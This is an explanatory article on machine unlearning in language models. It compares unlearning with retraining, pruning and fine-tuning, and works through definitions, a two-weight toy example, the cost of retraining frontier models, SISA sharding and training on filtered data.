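# Machine unlearning compared with retraining, pruning and fine-tuning for removing knowledge from language models

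## What removing knowledge from a language model can mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It consists mostly of numbers called weights, usually billions of them. During training, the model predicts each next word in passages from an enormous collection of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually follows more probable. The trained model can answer questions and write code. It may also contain information its developer wants to remove, such as a private person's address, long passages of a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon.

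A developer can remove unwanted knowledge from a language model in several ways. Retraining means training a new model from scratch on data without the unwanted text. Pruning sets individual weights or whole groups of weights to zero. Fine-tuning continues training the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Since about 2015, researchers in a field called machine unlearning have also looked for methods that remove selected information from a trained model and leave the rest intact, using much less computation than retraining.

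The first motive for removing knowledge from models was legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to make companies delete their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody has settled how far this right applies to models trained on the data. Scrapping a whole model because one person objects would be extreme, and retraining it for every objector would cost too much. Researchers therefore looked for a less drastic and less expensive method.

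### Why there is no record to delete

A database stores a phone number in a row that can be deleted, but a language model spreads what it learns across many shared weights. During training, each passage of text shifts many weights slightly, the next passage shifts the same weights again, and only the sum of the shifts remains. Weights that help produce one phone number also help produce other phone numbers, digits in general and ordinary English. According to Bogen and colleagues, there is no clean way to find a particular training example among a model's weights and remove it. A developer can delete the example from the training data, but this keeps it out of the model only if it is done before training.

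Researchers can now observe some of this mixing in individual neurons, the units in a network's feed-forward layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state in proportion to its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that pushes the output towards the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Each fact also depends on many neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong. A developer who switched off this neuron to remove the fact about the Gospel's author would therefore probably fail, and might weaken the fact about the password tool.

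The inside of a model can be at least partly interpreted. The neurons behind a fact mostly stood for concepts related to it, and a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. If he is right, it should be easier to find where a fact comes from. Removing the fact is a separate problem, because a neuron that is easy to interpret can still serve two facts.

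### The retrained model as the standard

A language model has no record to delete, so researchers usually define successful removal as leaving the model as it would have been if it had never seen the data. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives a formal version of this definition.

Let D be the full training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose effect on the model must be removed, and the retain set R is the rest of D. Train(R) means training from scratch on R alone, which produces the retrained model Θ_R. An unlearning method takes the original model and F, and returns an updated model Θ′.

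Training involves chance. The starting weights are random, as is the order of the passages, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definitions for this reason compare distributions, that is, all the models a procedure might produce together with their probabilities. With 𝓛 for "the distribution of", exact unlearning requires, for every D and every F within it,

𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R).

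Approximate unlearning relaxes this. One picks a measure of distance between distributions, Dist, and a tolerance τ, and requires

Dist(𝓛(Θ′), 𝓛(Θ_R)) ≤ τ.

The distance may concern the weights themselves or the model's behavior over some range of prompts. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much any single record may sway a computation. It demands that for every set S of possible outcomes

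Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and likewise with Θ′ and Θ_R exchanged. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. An outcome that retraining produces 10% of the time must then turn up after unlearning between about 9% and 11% of the time. Matching answers on a finite list of test questions is a much weaker thing, and does not amount to exact unlearning, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, note in their survey of the field.

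A model retrained without some of its data can often still answer more questions about that data than people expect. If thousands of web pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, a model trained without one of those pages will still get the question right. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with the memorization score, a measure from earlier work. A training example's score is the probability that a model answers it correctly after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. A picture of a cat mislabeled "chair" scores high, because a model trained on the picture may repeat the label and a model trained without it will not. An ordinary, correctly labeled cat scores near zero, so the right way to delete its influence may be to leave the model unchanged.

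Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example, so it shows how much training on one example helps the model with a different one. If a forget set has high memorization scores and low cross-influence, correct deletion removes the model's answers to the forget set and leaves its other answers unchanged. If both are high, correct deletion also makes other answers worse. Some loss on material that engineers meant to keep is therefore correct, because the retrained model shows it too, although engineers usually count all such loss as collateral damage.

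### Deleting data, removing a capability, stopping an output

The definition suits a person who wants a company to delete named records. It suits other requests less well.

A developer may want a model without useful knowledge of how to make a pathogen. Nobody can list every passage that taught the model something relevant, so the forget set can only be a sample. Triantafillou and colleagues formalize this goal using the complete set of training examples that carry the unwanted concept, which includes the forget set. The target is the model that training without the complete set would produce. They illustrate how this differs from removing only the forget set with a dataset of shapes and a forget set of two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three items still gets the two circles right, because many other circles remain, but gets the star wrong, because stars are rare. A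 model without the concept "circle or star" gets all three wrong, along with the circles and stars outside the forget set. The two targets are the same only when the forget set contains every example of the concept.

Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on removing corrupted training data. In these experiments, methods designed for cases where every corrupted example is known failed catastrophically when the experimenters identified only some of them.

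Capability removal also requires someone to decide how much related knowledge the model should lose, because this cannot be determined from the data. Yoon, Jun and No raise the question of whether a model that is to lose the fact that Paris is the capital of France should also stop agreeing that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. In the introductory essay *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) asks whether unlearning Joe Biden entails unlearning the color of Biden's cat.

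Suppression, a more modest goal, means stopping a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, for instance by training it to refuse certain questions. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a filter between it and the user. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppression and removal do not imply each other. A filter leaves the knowledge in place. Removal can also fail to suppress an output, which is easier to overlook. If a developer deletes every document that contains a certain phone number and retrains from scratch, the new model may still produce that number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Or a user may supply public details about someone whose medical records the developer has deleted, and the model may infer the person's health status from similar people who stayed in the data. A filter that blocks pictures of a copyrighted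 character such as Spiderman has to recognize him, so the product as a whole keeps the information that its image generator has lost.

Wrong answers alone are poor evidence of removal. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on facts one after another and tracking the log-probability it assigned to a plain statement of each. For some facts, which were trained by repeating the same statement, the model later answered none of the held-out questions correctly, but the statements still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. Something similar seems to happen with deliberate removal. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

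Yoon and colleagues describe a case in which the goals lead to completely different results. Suppose that a company trains its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's model, and its model gets better at mathematics. Later the company has to delete this data. It could teach the model to fail on the exact problems in the dataset, and the deletion would appear successful when tested on those problems. But the model would still be better at all other problems because of the unauthorized data. Proper deletion has to remove this skill to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack it. Many companies would not want that, and a method that deliberately preserves the skill may be useful to them, but it does not delete the influence of the data.

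### The dispute over the word

In 2026 two groups proposed nearly opposite definitions of "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would use "machine unlearning" only for deleting a precisely specified forget set, judged against a model retrained without that set. They would use terms such as suppression, editing or alignment for removing knowledge of a topic or training a model to refuse. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the deletion of specified data "untraining", because it reverses the effect of training on particular examples. They would keep "unlearning" for removal that extends beyond the forget set to the whole concept, because learning means generalizing beyond the examples.

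Yoon and colleagues' main concern is the evidence that unlearning has worked. Researchers cite deletion requests as the reason for their work, then measure success by how badly the model does on questions about the forget set. A model that refuses every question would do very well on this measure. Low scores are also the wrong target, because a model retrained without that data may still answer some of the questions.

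They consider the objection that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to obtain a standard of comparison. They answer that the difficulty of reaching a goal does not change the goal, and that researchers can use a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on the data. Another objection is that a retrained model may make things up where it lacks information. They reply that deletion was never meant to guarantee truthfulness. They grant that keeping users from extracting something is often all an application needs, but this is a different guarantee from deletion, and it fails if later changes to the model bring the content back.

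An obvious compromise is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers. Yoon and colleagues find this reasonable as long as each qualifier specifies what counts as evidence. Triantafillou and colleagues are less supportive, objecting that labels such as "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" don't make clear whether the first word describes the method's input or its output.

Both groups agree that a claim of removal needs a reference model, but they disagree about which one should define "unlearning". The narrow definition would exclude much of the language-model work now called unlearning. The broad definition relies on a complete set of examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues concede developers may be unable to specify. They also set aside very general capabilities because no natural set of examples corresponds to them. Most of the literature has adopted neither proposal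 and uses "unlearning" for all three goals.

### Three claims to test

In their January 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) distinguish unlearning from retraining, pruning and fine-tuning. They write that retraining from scratch is "computationally infeasible in most cases", and that pruning makes networks smaller but "does not selectively target knowledge". Fine-tuning, they write, may suppress some behaviors but "often introduces catastrophic forgetting of unrelated abilities", where catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data without the old. On their account, unlearning is defined by removing selected information while keeping the model generally useful.

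Lizzo and Heck give no experiment or citation for these three claims in that paragraph. The claims are testable, and they matter because a developer who accepted them would rule out three options before trying any. The claims about retraining and fine-tuning are hedged ("in most cases", "often"), but the claim about pruning is not, so one pruning method that does target knowledge would refute it.

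The claim about fine-tuning has a further difficulty, which is that most unlearning methods are themselves special kinds of fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues write the quantity that most optimization-based methods try to make small as

J(θ) = λ_f · L_f(θ) + λ_r · L_r(θ) + γ · Ω(θ, θ₀).

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ for the weights being revised. L_f is a removal loss, which differs from method to method, and L_r is an ordinary training loss on the retain set. Ω penalizes drift from the original weights, and the multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts. In gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, L_f is the usual training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. All of these methods are forms of fine-tuning, because the developer starts from a finished model and trains it further on chosen data.

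Liu says the same about the earlier literature, and Lizzo and Heck list "direct fine-tuning" among the unlearning methods. Liu's list of techniques from a 2023 unlearning competition also includes pruning the network and then fine-tuning it on the retain set. Retraining, pruning and fine-tuning are operations that might achieve the aim of unlearning. The contrast Lizzo and Heck draw makes sense only if "fine-tuning" means fine-tuning without any special steps to preserve what the model should keep.

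### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is small enough to work through by hand, and it already shows most of what can go right and wrong. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂.

The retain example is the input (1, 0) with the correct answer 1. The forget example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 3. Training on both gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the only weights that fit both examples. The developer now wants to remove the forget example.

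| Procedure | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Answer to retain input | Answer to forget input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training on both examples | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Retraining from zero on the retain example | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Pruning the smaller weight | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Pruning w₂ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain example only | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning the forget answer to 0 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
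| The same, while holding the retain answer at 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Retraining starts from (0, 0). The second entry of the retain input is zero, so training never changes w₂ and ends at (1, 0). This retrained model is the standard for comparison. It still answers the forget input, giving 1, as one would expect from the retain example alone.

Pruning the smaller weight, a common rule for shrinking networks, removes w₁ and ruins the answer that the developer wanted to keep. Pruning w₂ instead produces exactly the retrained model, because w₂ holds only what this model learned from the forget example.

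Fine-tuning on the retain example doesn't change the weights, because the model already gets that example right and there is no error to correct. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) proved the same for linear models with more weights than training examples in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. They found that fine-tuning on retained data leaves the model's answers on the forget data intact, whether or not the retained and forgotten data share features.

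Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) show more generally, in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, that if a model fits all its training data perfectly, the gradient of the training loss is zero. Any method that steps along that gradient, whether up on the forget set or down on the retain set, therefore leaves the model unchanged, except perhaps for added random noise. They also explain that fitting the retain set cannot define success, because the original model already does so. In the example, every pair (1, anything) fits the retain example, including the original (1, 2). They instead define the target as the simplest model that fits the retained data, such as the one with the smallest weights, which here is again (1, 0). Language models do not fit all their training text perfectly, so their gradients are not exactly zero and the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but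 it suggests that gradient-based unlearning may have a similar problem there.

Next, suppose that the developer fine-tunes the model to answer 0 to the forget input. Each step moves both weights by the same amount, since both inputs equal 1, and both end up 1.5 lower. The retain answer falls from 1 to −0.5, which is the damage Lizzo and Heck warn about. Requiring the retain answer to stay at 1 repairs this damage and gives the weights (1, −1). The model now passes both obvious tests, because it still answers 1 to the retain input and no longer answers 3 to the forget input. But the retrained model would have answered 1 to the forget input, not 0. Fine-tuning has suppressed the original output by pushing w₂ past zero, producing a model that training on the retain set would never have produced. The two models also differ on the input (0, 1), which is in neither set. The retrained model answers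 0, and the fine-tuned model answers −1.

If the developer had fine-tuned towards 1 instead of 0, while still holding the retain answer fixed, the result would have been exactly (1, 0). But this requires knowing that 1 is the right target, and developers usually have no such answer for a real language model. Liu asks, for example, what a model should think Biden is, if not a politician.

If one number changes, so that the retain input is (1, −1) with the answer still 1, and the forget example stays the same, training on both gives weights of (2, 1). Retraining from zero on the retain example gives (0.5, −0.5), which answers 0 to the forget input. Pruning w₁ leaves (0, 1) and a retain answer of −1, while pruning w₂ leaves (2, 0) and a retain answer of 2. Both retain answers are wrong, and both pruned models still give a nonzero answer to the forget input, because each weight now carries part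 of both examples. Fine-tuning towards a forget answer of 0, with no protection for the retain answer, did much harm before. Here it again lowers both weights by 1.5, but the result is (0.5, −0.5), exactly the same as retraining.

This happens because the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so changing the weights along one leaves the answer to the other unchanged, and 0 happens to be the answer that retraining gives. Whether pruning or fine-tuning works better depends on how the knowledge is stored in the weights, and any general ranking of the two would have been wrong in one of these two cases.

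Training determines how a language model lays out its knowledge. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories in two settings. In one, they repeated 100 ordinary stories 128 times, until the model had memorized them. In the other, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those as often. Both training sets also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once. They then tried two methods of locating the neurons responsible for the memorized text, so that they could switch them off. Both methods harmed general performance more when the target was ordinary stories. One of them removed the random strings very effectively but was less effective on the ordinary stories. Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear network, that under certain assumptions gradient descent does not settle on a solution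 that keeps memorized text apart from general features. Gradient descent favors small weights, and reusing existing features keeps the weights smaller than building separate ones would.

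## The cost of retraining from scratch, and attempts to divide it

Training mixes what a model learns from one passage with what it learns from all the others, so the surest way to remove a passage is to train a new model without it. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that this gives the person who asked for deletion a kind of certificate, because a model that never saw the data cannot have learned from it. Lizzo and Heck object that retraining is infeasible in most cases. Whether they are right depends mainly on the size of the model and how often the developer has to retrain it.

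### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

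Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with

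cost = C / (peak speed × utilization × 3600) × price per GPU-hour.

Denain and Wu assume that each GPU, the chip used for training, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. They also assume that a run achieves roughly 15% to 35% of that peak speed, a share called utilization. At 35% utilization and $2 an hour, repeating the Llama run would take about 30 million GPU-hours and cost about $61 million. On 16,000 GPUs, the most Meta used for the original run, this would take about 80 days. The run would not need constant attention, since the original stopped 466 times during one 54-day stretch, mostly because of hardware trouble, but required significant manual work only three times.

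Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so their total size can be a poor guide to the compute needed to train them. For these models, N counts only the weights used per token. Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, almost as many as the Llama model, but uses 13 billion per token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts Trinity Large's training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of Llama's.

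### What frontier runs cost in 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. A hundred thousand of these chips would need a little over three months to do this training. The figures are uncertain because they rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

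OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model in Epoch's database. Our World in Data lists it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, 25 times the Llama figure. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The outside tracking page *GPT 6* gives a guess of about January to July 2026 for pre-training. Under the assumptions used above for Llama, training Astra would have taken about 750 million GPU-hours and cost about $1.5 billion. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because newer chips do more work per hour and some stages of training use chips less efficiently.

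A developer that retrains a large model spends money and also gives up other uses of the same chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations, slightly more than Astra's, would need at least 200,000 GPUs. When OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, such a run would have tied up around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needs those chips to serve its customers and run experiments.

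But a company that can train such a model once can usually afford to train it twice. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The share was also small at two Chinese companies, about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer repeating a run already knows how to train the model and can skip nearly all of this work. OpenAI could have repeated its 2024 final runs for about a tenth of that year's research computing budget, but it could not have afforded to repeat them for each of a thousand people who wanted their data removed.

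### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict raw text. Developers would also have to repeat post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills. Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, each time collecting new human judgments of the model's answers and sampling new training examples from its latest models. Examples written by the original model may carry traces of the deleted data, so a strict retraining would have to generate them again. Meta also used the 405-billion-weight model to improve its smaller models, so the deletion would have to extend to those.

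Post-training now takes a larger share of the computing power used to train a model. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties, for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". OpenAI would have to repeat that work if it retrained Astra from scratch.

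Removal requests also keep arriving during retraining. Suppose that each run takes 80 days, that the next begins as soon as it ends, and that the developer holds new requests for the next run. Someone who asks the day after a run begins waits almost 160 days, and the developer's cluster is always retraining. Because Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, anyone who downloaded the old model would still have it after retraining.

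Finally, retraining removes a document's influence only if somebody has found the document. Before training Llama 3, Meta deleted near-duplicate documents and lines that appeared more than six times in a group of 30 million documents. A paragraph quoted in five otherwise different articles could pass both filters. If its author asked for deletion and Meta found only one of the articles, retraining would cost $61 million and leave the other four in the data.

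### One unlearning run beside one retraining

Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, calculated how much computation retraining and unlearning would take for Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights and three trillion training tokens. Retraining it would take 1.08 × 10²³ operations. Unlearning 2,000 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, about eight million tokens in all, would take 2.95 × 10¹⁷ operations with gradient ascent, about 366,000 times fewer. Methods that also train on retained text would take twice as many operations as gradient ascent.

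Retraining and unlearning both take compute proportional to the number of weights, so the weights cancel out and this ratio is the number of tokens in the full training data divided by the number the unlearning method processes. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B would therefore take about 1.9 million times as much compute as unlearning the same eight million tokens from it.

The table converts several of these figures with the same assumptions as before, 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

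| Job | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on 2,000 sequences, Yi-6B | 2.95 × 10¹⁷ | 0.24 | $0.50 |
| Training DatologyAI 3B | 1.8 × 10²² | 14,000 | $29,000 |
| Training Yi-6B | 1.08 × 10²³ | 87,000 | $170,000 |
| Training Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 million | $2.1 million |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30 million | $61 million |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 750 million | $1.5 billion |

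Unlearning also requires a search for good settings, because most of the methods Yao and colleagues tried ruined the model when the learning rate was too high or there were too many steps. But even a hundred trial runs of gradient ascent would cost about $50. The best-known unlearning experiment, on the Harry Potter books, took about one GPU-hour.

The two procedures produce different models, however. Yao and colleagues could not afford to retrain Yi-6B, so they estimated the effect of retraining by testing the original model on similar, unseen text. The model correctly predicted 80.7% of tokens in 2,000 files of computer code from its training data, and 72.9% in unseen code. Gradient ascent lowered the first figure to 78.2%, only about a third of the way to the second. But the unlearned model's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the tokens in a text on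 average, went slightly past the estimate for retraining.

A further test measured how well the forgotten files could be told apart from files the model had never seen. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect separation. The original model scored 82, and the models produced by the seven unlearning methods scored between 74 and 81. A retrained model should score near 50, unless the unseen files, which were newer, differed in other ways. Unlearning also made the model worse at programming. The share of problems it solved fell from 16.5% to 14.6% with gradient ascent, and to 2.4% with a method that combined gradient ascent with training on other code.

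Retraining the model without the 500 scientific papers would hardly have changed it. The model predicted 69.02% of tokens correctly in those papers and 68.98% in papers it had not seen. A developer who spent $170,000 on retraining could truthfully say the papers were gone, but a user would probably notice no difference.

### SISA, or retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to keep the certainty of retraining at a lower price. Since a developer cannot subtract one example's contribution from a trained model, the alternative is to go back to a copy saved before the example came in. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), ensures that such a copy always exists:

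1. Split the training data at random into shards, for example 20, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, in isolation from the others.
3. Cut each shard into slices, for example 50, and add them to the training one at a time. Save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, run all 20 models and combine their answers, most simply by majority vote.

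When a deletion request arrives, the developer looks up the example's shard and slice, loads the checkpoint from just before that slice, deletes the example and resumes training. Neither the checkpoint nor the other 19 models were trained on the example, so this is exact unlearning in the sense that it matches training a new set of 20 models without the example. A single model trained on all the remaining data might be much better.

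With 20 shards, one request means retraining on at most 5% of the data. Further requests fall on other shards. A given shard escapes k random requests with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

If deletion requests fall at random across 20 shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is 64% for 20 requests and over 99% for 100. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard. For 20 shards, that is 60 requests, at which the expected share is 95%.

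SISA also saves more when each request needs a quick response. Handling 20 requests one by one means retraining on 5% of the data each time, which adds up to one full training run, compared with 20 for ordinary retraining. If the developer collects all 20 requests first, SISA retrains 64% of the shards, while ordinary retraining needs only one full run.

Slicing reduces retraining somewhat further. If training goes through a shard's slices once, in order, a random example lies on average halfway through, so the developer repeats about half of the shard's training to remove it.

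Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices on classifiers, models that choose one label from a fixed list. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on the SVHN dataset. The formula predicts speed-ups of about 3.0 and 1.7 from sharding alone, so slicing presumably supplied the rest. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both datasets. On ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the model's top five guesses included the right label less often, a drop of 19.45 percentage points.

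### Why language models are hard to divide

The loss on ImageNet suggests that a language model would also perform worse if its training data were split into shards. Each shard's model learns from a twentieth of the data, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the result as an ensemble of weak learners. If Llama's training data were split into 20 shards, each model would get 780 billion tokens. A fact that appears in a single document would be in only one model's training data, and the other 19 models could outvote that model. This might be welcome for a private address, but the ensemble could also lose useful knowledge, much of which is rare.

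Combining the models' answers is also difficult. A majority vote works when every model picks from the same short list of labels, but two models can write correct answers that share few words. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) faced this problem when it applied SISA to models that generate data, and it pooled samples from each model. This works for a synthetic dataset but not for an answer to a question. A language model could instead average the 20 models' probabilities for each next token. All 20 would then have to run for every token, so if each were as large as the original, every answer would take 20 times as much computation. Smaller models would need less computation but would probably be weaker.

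Yao and colleagues left SISA out of their comparison because storing so many intermediate models takes too much memory. This seems a lesser problem for a large company. A thousand checkpoints of a 405-billion-weight model, at two bytes per weight, take up about 810 terabytes, or several times that with the extra numbers needed to resume training. Storing them is expensive, but costs far less than a $61 million training run. Retraining is a bigger obstacle. Repeating five percent of the Llama run would cost about $3 million, or half that with slicing, which is still far too much to spend on removing one person's address.

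Sharding saves less retraining when the aim is to remove knowledge of a topic. If 100 documents discuss the topic and are randomly distributed across 20 shards, a single request requires retraining almost the whole system. A developer can reduce this by putting documents likely to be removed in the same shard, but must predict the requests correctly before training begins. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this approach for a company operating in countries where people differ in how often they request deletion, and it further reduced the expected retraining time.

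Another approach is to leave most of the model undivided. Yao and colleagues mention two versions of SISA for language models that classify text, such as BERT. SISA-FC retrains only the final layers, and SISA-A retrains only adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose main weights stay fixed. Both need far less computation because they don't retrain the shared model. On harder image tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues similarly started each shard's model from one already trained on other data, which reduced the accuracy loss to about two points.

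These savings come with a narrower guarantee. The developer can delete data used to train the adapters, but anything the shared model learned in pre-training stays. Sharded adapters therefore suit a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' records, but do not help a novelist whose book was in the pre-training data. Recent work has still mostly been on classifiers. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) developed new versions of SISA for networks that label images. The review *Machine Unlearning* (2026) ran its own benchmark on DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, after training it to sort news stories into four categories.

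### When unlearning can be cheaper in theory

SISA reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. For approximate unlearning, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Forget?*, proved the first upper and lower bounds on how much computation the best method needs relative to retraining, measured on the hardest problem of a given type. They found three regimes. In one, no method can use less computation than retraining. In another, unlearning is trivial, because adding random noise to the old model is enough. Between these extremes, unlearning can take much less computation than retraining. The regime depends on the number of examples to forget, the number of dimensions in the problem and the strictness of the privacy requirement.

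A toy calculation shows why strictness matters. Suppose each training step halves the distance to the best weights for the retained data. Retraining starts 1,000 units away, while unlearning starts from the old model, which is only 1 unit away because the forget set is small. After the last step, the developer adds noise, which hides any remaining distance below a certain tolerance.

| Tolerance | Steps to unlearn | Steps to retrain |
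|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 20 |
| 10⁻¹² | 40 | 50 |

Starting from the old model instead of from scratch saves ten steps, whatever the tolerance. With a loose tolerance, those ten steps are all the training needed, and with a very strict one they are a small fraction of it. A larger forget set would move the best weights further from the old model, so starting there would save fewer steps.

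Van Waerebeke and colleagues assume that the training loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that the unlearning method cannot use the forget data. Neither assumption fits the experiments on Yi-6B, since a language model's loss is not convex and gradient ascent works directly on the forget data. The bounds therefore cannot be used to work out how little computation unlearning a language model requires. They do suggest caution about ratios like 366,000 to 1, because the computation needed for unlearning depends heavily on the tolerance required, and Yao and colleagues' methods come with no guaranteed tolerance.

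### Where retraining is affordable

It is fair to call retraining "infeasible" for a deployed frontier model that has to handle each deletion request as it arrives. Even SISA would cost millions of dollars per request for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and would probably make the model much worse.

Calling retraining impractical is an overstatement for small models. Training a model with three billion weights on a trillion tokens costs around $29,000, which a company could spend every few months if it handled deletion requests in batches. This may be too much for a university laboratory that wants to compare dozens of unlearning methods with retrained models. Such laboratories do much of the research in this field, so their budgets may be one reason why papers so often call retraining impractical.

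Removing data that entered during fine-tuning does not require retraining from scratch. A developer who kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can delete the records and repeat that stage. Yao and colleagues note that fine-tuning datasets typically have about a million tokens or fewer, while pre-training data has trillions. For a model the size of Yi-6B, one pass over a million tokens takes about two minutes on a single GPU. This removes the influence of the deleted records exactly, provided that none of them were also in the pre-training data.

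Developers replace their models regularly, and they can delete data before a planned training run without adding to the cost of the training itself. Retraining an old model just to match its abilities also gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of about three each year, and that computation per dollar grows about 1.35 times a year. Together these cut the cost about fourfold each year. If both trends held, a model as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, which cost $61 million to train in 2024, would cost about $4 million to train two years later. Until the new model replaces the old one, though, the old one keeps what it learned, and a person who asked for deletion has to wait.

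## Training from scratch on filtered data

Data filtering means leaving unwanted text out of a new model's training data. Lizzo and Heck's survey says that retraining trivially eliminates unwanted data, which is nearly true for a single named document. Keeping a model from learning about biological weapons is harder, because the developer has to find the relevant text among hundreds of millions of documents, and the model may still acquire the knowledge in some other way.

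In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed material on dangerous biology. All the models had the same design, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models are close to the standard for successful unlearning, which is a model retrained without the unwanted data. They differ slightly from that standard because some of the remaining text was repeated to reach 550 billion tokens.

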